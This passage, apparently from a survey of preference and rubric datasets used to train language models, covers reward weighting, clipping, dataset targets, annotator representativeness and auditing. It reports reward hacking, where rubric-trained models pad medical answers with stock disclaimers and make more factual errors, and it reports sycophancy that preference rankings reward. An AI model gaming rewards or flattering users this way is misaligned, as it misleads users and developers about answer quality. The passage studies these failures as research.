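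Gains differ because some criteria are vaguer and because a judge checks some things better than others. Fan and colleagues measured the gains on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for each criterion, using Mistral 7B as the judge. The mean was 22.0 and the standard deviation was 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the mean therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as a criterion one standard deviation below it, even though both have the same stated weight.

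To find out when this changes a ranking, Fan and colleagues take a response $i$ that satisfies more criteria than response $j$. With $S_i$ and $S_j$ for the numbers satisfied and $\bar\Delta$ for the average gain, the difference in reward is

$$R_i-R_j=\frac{\bar\Delta(S_i-S_j)}{K}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(z_{ik}-z_{jk})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})$$

The baselines cancel because both responses share them. The first term is the lead that response $i$ would have if every gain were equal. The middle term is the effect of the unequal gains, and the last term contains the judge's errors.

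The middle term can reverse a ranking, as in this example with invented scores for two answers to the frozen Python question. Response A gives the correct command and warns about unsaved work. Response B does neither but mentions macOS, which a judge can check very easily.

| Criterion | Gain | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct command | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Warns about unsaved work | 5 | 3 | −2 |
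| Mentions macOS | 18 | −9 | 9 |

The average gain is 9. A satisfies one more criterion than B, which adds 9/3 = 3 points, but the unequal gains subtract 6. B wins by 3 points because the judge gives such high confidence on macOS.

Unequal gains can also help when the better response is the one that satisfies the high-gain criterion. On PointRubric, Mistral's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the middle term favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

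### Why equalising the gains made rankings worse

An obvious remedy is to rescale each criterion's scores so that they average 0 for responses that fail it and 1 for responses that satisfy it. This requires the true labels, which developers don't normally have, but Fan and colleagues tried it on datasets that include them. Their second dataset, RubricHub-6, has six responses to each prompt, 16 criteria per rubric, and labels that come from a model's review.

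The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each method put all the responses in the right order. "Probabilities" means the judge's score is converted to the judge's probability of answering yes. The clipping method in the last row is described below.

| Scores | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
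| Raw, equalised | 70.3 | 12.4 | 79.1 | 22.0 |
| Probabilities | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Probabilities, equalised | 71.7 | 12.6 | 82.5 | 30.6 |
| Yes/no votes | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Clipped | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Equalising the gains lowered accuracy in all four settings, for both raw scores and probabilities. Fan and colleagues explain that dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. In the Python example, a 2-point error is half the gain for the correct command but a ninth of the gain for mentioning macOS. After rescaling, both criteria have the same average effect, but the score for the correct command is much noisier.

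The procedure probably exaggerates how much accuracy raw scores lose. If every response satisfies a criterion, or every response fails it, there is no gain to measure, so Fan and colleagues left that criterion's scores unchanged. Such a criterion can't affect the correct order, but its errors stay on the original scale while the gains of the other criteria shrink to 1 from roughly 22. Probabilities avoid most of this mismatch because they already lie between 0 and 1, and equalising them reduced accuracy less in every setting. They therefore give a fairer estimate of how much accuracy is lost by equalising.

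Applying a rubric's stated weights did not reliably improve accuracy. PointRubric gives its "hard" criteria a weight of 3 and its "soft" ones a weight of 1. In a further test, Fan and colleagues used these weights both to define the correct order and to combine the judge's scores. Compared with equal weights, this lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. Learned weights improved accuracy in nine of the ten, but learning them requires a labelled dataset.

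### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues propose a correction that limits how much any one criterion can contribute. For each prompt, it pools the scores of all responses on all criteria, sorts them, and splits them into a low group and a high group where the scores are closest to their own group's median. It then clips every score to the range between the two groups' medians. The reward is the average of the clipped scores, and the method doesn't need true labels.

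In the Python example, the two medians are −2 and 3. Response A's scores become 2, 3 and −2, and B's become −2, −2 and 3. A now wins by 1.33 points, because mentioning macOS can no longer outweigh the other two criteria together.

Clipping had the highest accuracy in every column of the table, but by very different margins. With Qwen as the judge, its net gain over raw scores was 29 correctly ordered prompts out of 565 on RubricHub-6, but only two on PointRubric. On a separate PointRubric test set with equal weights, clipping was more accurate than raw scores with Mistral (80.2% against 75.8%) but less accurate with Qwen (81.0% against 81.6%). Capping only the high scores worked almost as well as clipping at both ends (1,004 correct orders against 1,007, out of 1,964), so most of the benefit seems to come from limiting very confident yeses.

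Fan and colleagues then used the rewards to train Mistral 7B on writing tasks, with Qwen as the judge. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On WritingBench, a test scored by a separate critic model, the model scored 43.3 before training. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, on probabilities to 48.5 and on clipped scores to 52.2, averaged over three runs each. This is good evidence that clipping makes a better reward for that model, but these results don't show whether each criterion had its intended influence.

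### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Even with a perfect judge and equal gains, a rubric can favour one kind of quality by having more items about it. A medical rubric might have 20 items for facts the answer should mention and one item that forbids false statements. Each weight may look reasonable by itself, but together the 20 items strongly reward the model for adding material.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this pattern at scale in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions, using RubricHub's rubrics and a strong model judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They had another model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Items that reward a response for including something held 90.2% of the total weight.

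| What the item checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| All presence items | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
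| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| All absence items | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The biggest improvement was on items that ask for disclaimers, which a model can satisfy with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. The small decline in absence items came entirely from those that forbid something specific, such as inventing eligibility criteria, while the items about factual errors were satisfied slightly more often.

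Under these weights, a rise of one percentage point across the presence items offsets the reward lost from a fall of about 10 points across the absence items. Presence items are also easier to write, because a rubric author can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every way it might mislead.

Training nearly tripled the average response length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three leading models to compare the responses before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

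The judges without the rubric weren't entirely neutral, because their instructions strongly emphasized accuracy and brevity. They had to count false claims and mark down long lists that contained several errors. Some of the reversal therefore reflects a change of criteria. But a developer of medical models would presumably care about the drop in factual correctness whichever instructions they preferred.

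For the same prompt, responses that satisfied more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was essentially unrelated to presence items, which suggests that the model made more mistakes mainly because it wrote more. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They didn't test the explanation directly by training a model on a rubric with more weight on absence items.

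### The HealthBench comparison

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. HealthBench gives negative points for some faults, so absence items have more weight there.

| | RubricHub medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on presence items | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Weight on absence items | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| Presence items satisfied | 27.6% → 42.5% | 40.6% → 49.3% |
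| Absence items satisfied | 51.6% → 49.6% | 71.2% → 70.9% |
| Response length, in characters | 2,086 → 5,778 | 2,067 → 3,444 |
| Change in overall rating without a rubric | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The pattern is the same but weaker. The smaller drop must come from something other than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, such as the kinds of question it contains. The same trained model produced both sets of results, HealthBench's rubrics played no part in its training, and the ratings in the last row didn't use a rubric at all.

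HealthBench provides a useful check on the judge used in training. With a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277 while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.316 by the end of training. The weaker judge often gave credit when a response met only part of a rubric item or just touched on its topic. Of the items it newly credited, the three reference models unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. An item that a judge credits this freely keeps its full weight, but much of that weight goes to responses that don't satisfy it.

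### What a single label loses

Combining criteria into one label fixes their relative weights. Suppose response A scores 3 points higher than B on helpfulness and 2 points lower on safety. With equal weights, A wins by 1 point, but if safety counts double, B wins by 1. A developer who has both scores can produce either label, while one who has only the combined label would have to collect new labels to change the priorities.

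*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from Peking University, has preferences on 166,800 pairs of responses, with separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. It also includes a single overall preference that trades off the two. In the paper's example, a user asks how to get the most effective poisons. The response that complies is labelled more helpful, the refusal is labelled safer, and the overall label favours the refusal. HH-RLHF would record only the harm judgement for a pair like this.

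Annotators and a model also labelled about 265,000 responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as safe or unsafe in absolute terms. They labelled about 46% as unsafe, and assigned these to 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. A developer using the dataset can therefore tell a pair with one safe response from a pair with two unsafe ones, which HH-RLHF's labels don't distinguish.

To compare the two kinds of preference, Ji and colleagues trained three Llama-based models on the overall labels and on the separate labels. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting version.

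| Starting model | Overall label: helpfulness | Overall label: harmlessness | Separate labels: helpfulness | Separate labels: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels gave better results in all six comparisons, though the gain in Alpaca1's harmlessness was negligible. The gains can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the training methods also differed. Ji and colleagues used standard RLHF with the overall labels and Safe RLHF with the separate ones. Safe RLHF trains separate models for reward and harm, and optimizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. It also used the safe/unsafe labels, so it had more information than standard RLHF.

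Separate labels also make it easier to find pairs where criteria conflict, whatever the training method. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, searched PKU-SafeRLHF for pairs in which the more helpful response was also the less safe one, and used them to study the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. With only an overall label, they would have had to judge every pair again to find these conflicts.

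### Measuring weights from rankings

Gaebler and colleagues also developed a way to estimate how much each criterion influences a set of preferences. They had a model turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how its models should behave, into 329 rubric items. They used 89 of these in their experiments, mostly items on which the responses differed enough to be informative.

They then worked with three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the constitution and ranked several responses to each prompt, by picking the best response, then the best of the remainder, and so on. The same model also scored every response on each item. If $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ on item $k$, the fitted reward is

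$$r(x,y)=\sum_k\beta_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

At each step of a ranking, the probability of picking a response is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. With only two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting finds the coefficients $\beta_k$ that make the observed rankings most probable, so a positive coefficient means that more of that behaviour raises the reward.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, which here means changing a judgement to suit what the user seems to want. Yet sycophancy had a positive coefficient in Gemma's rankings, while its coefficient was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's result shows that a model instructed to avoid something can still produce preferences that reward it.

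The coefficient may not mean that Gemma favoured sycophancy itself. Gaebler and colleagues fitted 89 coefficients to about 800 rankings, and each coefficient depends on the other 88 items. If the more sycophantic responses were also better in some way that the other items failed to capture, the sycophancy coefficient could reflect that difference. But training a model on this reward would still encourage sycophancy, whatever the reason for the coefficient.

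Because the coefficient was visible, Gaebler and colleagues could replace it with a penalty. They also penalised disagreeing with the user for show, since otherwise a model could look less sycophantic by contradicting everyone. They used the modified reward to choose the best of several responses to each training prompt, then fine-tuned the models on those responses. To test the models, they asked each one to rate a piece of writing out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it.

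Stronger penalties narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for arguments, although the sycophancy training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of it remained even when avoiding sycophancy took priority over everything else in the reward. Gaebler and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to errors in the sycophancy scores.

However, adjusting weights can't remove a real conflict between criteria. Raising the weights on four helpfulness items made the models more helpful in answering harmful requests, but also more harmful. The weights let a developer set the balance between helpfulness and safety, but someone still has to decide what that balance should be.

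In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The rollback alone doesn't show whether the weighting of the training signals caused the sycophancy.

### Constraining the signs

Correcting coefficients one at a time works only for problems that a developer notices. Gaebler and colleagues therefore also fitted the reward with a constraint on every item that has an agreed direction:

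$$\beta_k\ge 0\ \text{ for desirable behaviours},\qquad \beta_k\le 0\ \text{ for undesirable ones}$$

The rankings still determine how much each item counts, but a fault can't count in a response's favor. Two items, for liberal and conservative argument, had no constraint because people don't agree on which direction is better. Gaebler and colleagues report that the constrained reward gave qualitatively similar results in their experiments.

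The constraint is weaker than a penalty. If the rankings favour sycophancy, its fitted coefficient will usually be zero, so sycophancy will have no direct effect on the reward. The fit could still reward it indirectly through a permitted item. For example, if sycophantic responses score highly for warmth, a larger positive coefficient on warmth would restore some of the preference for them.

An experiment on gender bias suggests that the choice of rubric items can matter more than the sign constraint. Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one done mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job, then trained models on the resulting rewards. The share of stereotypical recommendations rose substantially with ordinary neural reward models but hardly changed with rubric-based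 rewards, whether or not the signs were constrained.

Gaebler and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of the rubric. Its discrimination item measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but not which of them benefits, so no coefficient on that item can reward stereotypes specifically. However, they fitted the rubric-based rewards to 200 job comparisons plus unaltered rankings from their three other experiments, but fine-tuned the neural models on 400 job comparisons alone. The unaltered rankings may have diluted the bias in the rubric-based rewards, so the rubric may not fully explain the difference.

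## Which cases and which people a dataset should represent

A dataset is balanced only relative to a target share for each kind of request, and the data can't determine what those targets should be. A developer could match the requests people actually send, give every kind of request an equal share, weight each kind by how serious errors would be, or follow a written specification of how the model should behave. The target share for the same kind of request can differ by a factor of 100 or more depending on which approach the developer chooses.

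### Matching actual usage

The argument for matching a dataset to usage assumes that a model should serve the people who use it, that every request matters equally, and that next month's requests will resemble last month's. If all three hold, logged traffic is the right target, because the average loss over it is the average loss users will experience. Matching usage also means the developer doesn't have to decide which topics deserve attention.

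A model's faults affect its traffic, so a dataset that matches the traffic can under-represent people the model serves badly. Suppose speakers of one language would send 4% of all requests if the model served them well, but half of those requests never arrive because people have given up after poor answers. Their share of the logged requests is then about 2%. A developer who matches the dataset to the log gives the language about half the weight it should have, which may keep the answers poor and discourage those speakers from returning.

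### Giving every cell an equal share

Giving each cell an equal share of the dataset makes sense if nobody can predict which cells will matter, and if people with unusual requests have as strong a claim to a good answer as everyone else. It also protects small cells from neglect.

But when every category gets an equal share, the mix depends on how the developer defines the categories. With five prompt types, coding gets 20% of the data. If the developer splits coding into Python, JavaScript, C++ and SQL, there are eight types and coding gets 50%, though users want the same things as before. Categories of harm are just as flexible. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited safety datasets in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* and found at least ten incompatible schemes for labelling harm. One benchmark has 6 broad categories and 32 narrow ones, and equal shares at one level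 can produce very unequal shares at the other.

A small minimum share for each cell gives much of the same protection and is less sensitive to where the lines fall.

### Weighting by the cost of errors

The cost argument starts from the premise that a developer should reduce the total harm from errors, and that some errors do far more harm than others. Let $f_c$ be a cell's share of traffic, $e_c$ the model's error rate there and $k_c$ the average cost of an error. The cell's share of the expected cost is

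$$q_c=\frac{f_c\,e_c\,k_c}{\sum_j f_j\,e_j\,k_j}$$

Suppose 0.1% of users' questions are about overdoses, and an error on one of them does 200 times as much harm as an error on any other question. If error rates are equal, overdose questions account for 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 units of harm and all other questions for 0.999, so the overdose share is 0.2/1.199, or about 17%. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would include 10 about overdoses if it matched usage, and about 1,670 if it matched harm.

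The weakness is that the 200 is a guess, and the target is very sensitive to it:

| Cost of an overdose error, relative to others | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.8% |
| 200 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% |

Two careful people could easily disagree by that much. They would also have to agree on whose harm counts, since a developer might treat an embarrassing headline as worse than an unpublicized failure that hurts a user more. A single cell can also contain errors that do different amounts of harm, such as refusing to tell a parent what to do about an overdose and helping someone plan one.

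The 17% is also a share of the weight, not necessarily of the pairs. If the model learns the right behaviour from 300 examples, another 1,370 of the same kind will add little.

### Following a written specification

A dataset can be designed to cover a specification of what the model should do, such as Claude's constitution. The argument for this is that the developer has already decided how the model should behave, that outsiders can read and criticise those decisions, and that the training data should cover every instruction. The data would then include examples for a clause about suicidal users, however rare such users are.

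A specification may lack guidance on how much data each clause should get. If each of Gaebler and colleagues' 329 rubric items from Claude's constitution got an equal share, topics that take more sentences to explain would get more weight.

Abstract instructions also leave much of the choice between two concrete responses unsettled. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this problem in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with 21 language models. The 1,396 participants in the analysis rated how much they cared about seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity, before they scored 29,347 responses. Features the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as text measures designed to capture the seven attributes.

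People who said they cared more about an attribute favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but their stated priorities didn't predict which measurable features of a response they would reward. These were individuals' priorities rather than a developer's rules, so comparing them to a specification is only an analogy. Still, the result suggests that a word like "factual" needs worked examples before people can use it to decide which response to prefer.

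Three of the four targets fit into the formula that weights errors by seriousness. Matching usage is correct if every error is equally likely and equally serious. Equal shares are correct if, at equal error rates, errors on a request that is one-tenth as common are ten times as serious. Both rely on unstated assumptions about seriousness, so rough but explicit estimates of it are easier to defend. The fourth target, a specification, defines what counts as an error.

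### Why representative annotators can produce an unrepresentative model

The targets so far have concerned requests, but the labels also depend on who gives them. A developer might want annotators who resemble its product's users or a whole country's population. Either way, it may expect a good sample of people to produce a model that reflects them.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that standard training doesn't work like this. Suppose a share $p$ of a population prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. The best policy then follows the same formula as the refusals in mixed safety data, with the population's split in place of the numbers of harmful and harmless pairs:

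$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the majority's odds to at least the tenth power. If the reference model has no preference and $\beta$ is 0.1, a model trained on a population split 80 to 20 gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time. Even with a 55 to 45 split, it gives that response 88% of the time.

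Better sampling can't fix this, because the distortion happens after sampling. For the model to answer 80 to 20, the labels would have to be split about 53.5 to 46.5, which would misrepresent the population. This result describes the best possible policy. Real training may stop well short of it, but still pushes the model in the same direction.

Exaggerating the majority is sometimes useful. If a question has a right answer and each annotator picks it 70% of the time, a model that copied the annotators' split would be wrong 30% of the time, while the amplified model would be wrong only 0.02% of the time. Slocum and colleagues concede this. Much of the disagreement among HH-RLHF's raters, for example, is probably random error. But the formula treats a 70 to 30 split the same way whether the minority made a mistake or holds a different view.

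Their remedy, soft preference learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with strength $\beta$, keeps responses likely under the reference model. The other, with strength $\alpha$, rewards variety. For two responses, the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives standard training. Setting $\alpha=1$ reproduces the population's split, apart from a small influence from the reference model. Values between the two worked best, since too much variety lowered quality. On mathematics problems with up to 128 attempts each, the more varied models did better on the hard ones and standard DPO did better on the rest.

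### When the candidate responses are too alike

Amplification matters only if the dataset has recorded the disagreement, and often it hasn't. For example, some users who write that they are struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the labels can't show this difference, whoever the annotators are.

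*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, on topics such as travel and writing, and picked one of four responses to each. Three were hand-curated, one for each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

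The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family authority, to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country most people fell near the middle, but substantial numbers fell in each of the four corners. The two scales explained little of the difference between countries, so most of the disagreement was among people in the same country, and recruiting from more countries would not by itself capture it.

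The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner for secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human scores were in the same region, meaning they were at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores. This figure measures overlap in values, not how many people would like the answers. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

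This uniformity carries over into preference data, where annotators usually choose among at most four responses. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values and 30% contained one with survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't reliably help.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They prompt one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a response expressing traditional values to 60%, and with one expressing survival values to 53%.

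To see whether the extra variety helps training, they built three datasets from PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o chose the response that best expressed a given value, and they trained models to prefer that value. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, expressed the value more than the original model did. A score of 50% means no change.

| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, negatively correlated responses |
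|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Asking a single model for varied answers, a method called negatively correlated sampling, made a large difference, while using 21 models instead of one had little effect. Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, negatively correlated sampling did better than both alternatives in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt.

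GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, and it agreed with hand labels only 78% to 86% of the time. The datasets can still be compared because they all had the same judge. But the judge always favoured a single value, whereas a real group of annotators would give conflicting labels. The experiment shows that models can learn these preferences from the data, but not that a model trained on a whole population's preferences would represent that population.

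### Who labelled Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling to build Community Alignment, a dataset with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. By contrast, HH-RLHF is entirely in English, and its labels came from 115 people.

The researchers wanted the survey to represent each country's population and the dataset to represent the people there who use generative AI, matched on age, gender, education and ethnicity. The dataset missed its target in several ways. Men made up 69% of the Indian annotators. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the labelling software. Annotators needed some English to read the instructions, which probably excluded many people with less schooling. In France, half of the annotators had at least some graduate education, and only 6.5%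 had gone no further than secondary school.

A second round of recruitment helped, and the researchers also picked out a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance it on education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative. Balancing also meant leaving out 39% of the annotators.

The choice of prompts also reflects what a dataset is meant to represent. The instructions for generating the preset prompts excluded physical and mental health, politics and hate speech, among other subjects. These exclusions suit a study of everyday use, but a developer who weights cells by how serious errors in them would be would need many of the excluded cases.

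At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so a developer can estimate how opinion splits on a particular question. The developer still has to decide how to handle that disagreement in training. Pooling the labels and training a single model with standard DPO will tend to favour the majority's view at the expense of the others.

### Safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French

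A dataset can include a language and still lack most of what its speakers need. Onuoha and colleagues examined 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, which they chose to represent languages with low, middle and high amounts of available data. They assessed each language within a dataset separately, which gave 25 cases. Most of the datasets contain labelled posts or test prompts rather than preference pairs, but developers could draw on them for safety prompts.

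The table shows where the text for each kind of harm comes from. "Native" means people wrote the text in that language, and "adapted" means native speakers adjusted a translation to the local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
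| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

French and Swahili each have native text for four kinds of harm, and Hausa for two. None of the datasets covers self-harm in Hausa. That gap is especially worrying because people often talk about self-harm indirectly, and a translated English prompt is unlikely to contain the local euphemisms. Three of the five native Hausa datasets label posts for hate or offensive speech. If a model's Hausa training data came mostly from these posts, the model could associate the language itself with abuse, as with the identity terms in HH-RLHF.

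Scarcity only partly explains which languages have data on which topics. Swahili has native data on misinformation and French doesn't, because researchers built a Swahili dataset around an election. Swahili also has less data than it seems to, since four of its datasets reuse the same pool of tweets. One of them has a stated size of 101,014 items, but its creators merged these from three earlier collections.

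Translation quality can vary by language and type of text even under the same procedure. One project used the same translation system for Hausa and Swahili and had one native speaker check 20 samples in each language. The policy documents scored 93.3 in Swahili but 66.4 in Hausa, and the project released the Hausa versions even though its pass mark was 70. The Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so the problem was specific to the policy documents.

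Only one team member graded each case, and the team found the datasets by following citations, so it may have missed some. Three languages are also too few to establish a general rule. But the empty cells still show that a language's share of the data is a poor guide to what that language's data covers.

### When a recorded preference isn't a stable attitude

The case for representing disagreement depends on the labels recording real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, then answer differently when asked again. The researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

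In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, they judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed fair the first time and evasive the second.

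PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, contains inconsistent ratings. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request.

This evidence concerns scores on a scale, and preference pairs require less consistency from annotators. An annotator who is generous one day and harsh the next may still pick the same response both times, because a change in mood that shifts both scores equally doesn't alter which is higher. Inconsistent scores therefore don't show that the same share of preference labels is unreliable.

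Giving inconsistent annotators less weight changes the verdicts as well as the noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. Part of the difference could come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, filtering would favour strict annotators whether or not they were more thoughtful.

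The choice matters most where people are nearly evenly split. At $\beta=0.1$, if 55% of people prefer one of two responses, the model gives that response 88% of the time. If filtering lowers that share to 45%, the model gives it only 12% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping or downweighting non-attitudes, rewriting questions that prompt people to construct a preference, and using methods that represent disagreement only for stable attitudes. This approach is more promising than ranking people by reliability. In the 44 PRISM cases, all the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, so a developer could drop those items and keep the annotators. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so screening people by these traits wouldn't work. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether any such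 weighting produces a better reward model.

Weighting individuals also takes a lot of data about each one. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed in stable ways, especially in how much they valued length. But with a median of six conversations per person, they could estimate those differences only poorly. Using personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone pooled improved them by 1.11 points. Community Alignment has a median of 26 conversations per person, which should make such estimates more reliable.

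## How to audit a preference dataset

Once a developer has chosen a target, an audit can measure how far the dataset falls short of it. A full audit has six steps, and each can reveal faults that the others miss.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the grid and the target | Cells that nobody planned for | Distinctions the grid leaves out |
| Label the prompts | Which kinds of request the data contains | Its own labelling errors, unless people check a sample |
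| Count the pairs | Empty and undersized cells | Pairs that teach the model nothing |
| Compare chosen with rejected responses | Misleading cues and missing comparisons | Whether a model will learn them |
| Measure agreement | Careless or disputed labels | Mistakes that all the labellers share |
| Train a model and test each cell | Effects on behaviour | Faults that the test prompts don't touch |

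### Fix the grid and the target

The auditor should write down the grid and the target shares before counting anything, because seeing the counts first makes it tempting to choose targets the data already meets. Each cell needs a minimum number of pairs as well as a target share. The grid also needs an "other" row, and if more than a few percent of the prompts end up there, the grid is probably missing a type of request.

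It also helps to record which kinds of response each pair compares, since prompt types and criteria don't show this. For safety data, four kinds of comparison cover most pairs: an answer beats a refusal, a refusal beats a harmful answer, one answer beats another, or one refusal beats another. The red-teaming half of HH-RLHF appears well covered when pairs are counted by prompt type alone, but counting by comparison would have exposed its shortage of pairs in which a thoughtful refusal beats a flat one.

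### Label the prompts

People can label a few thousand prompts by hand. For a larger dataset, a model usually labels everything and people check a sample. Small error rates matter a lot for rare prompt types. Suppose 2% of the prompts are borderline, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of the dataset, more than three times the true share, and only 27% of the flagged prompts are really borderline. If a hand-checked sample gives the classifier's error rates, the auditor can recover the true share:

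$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02$$

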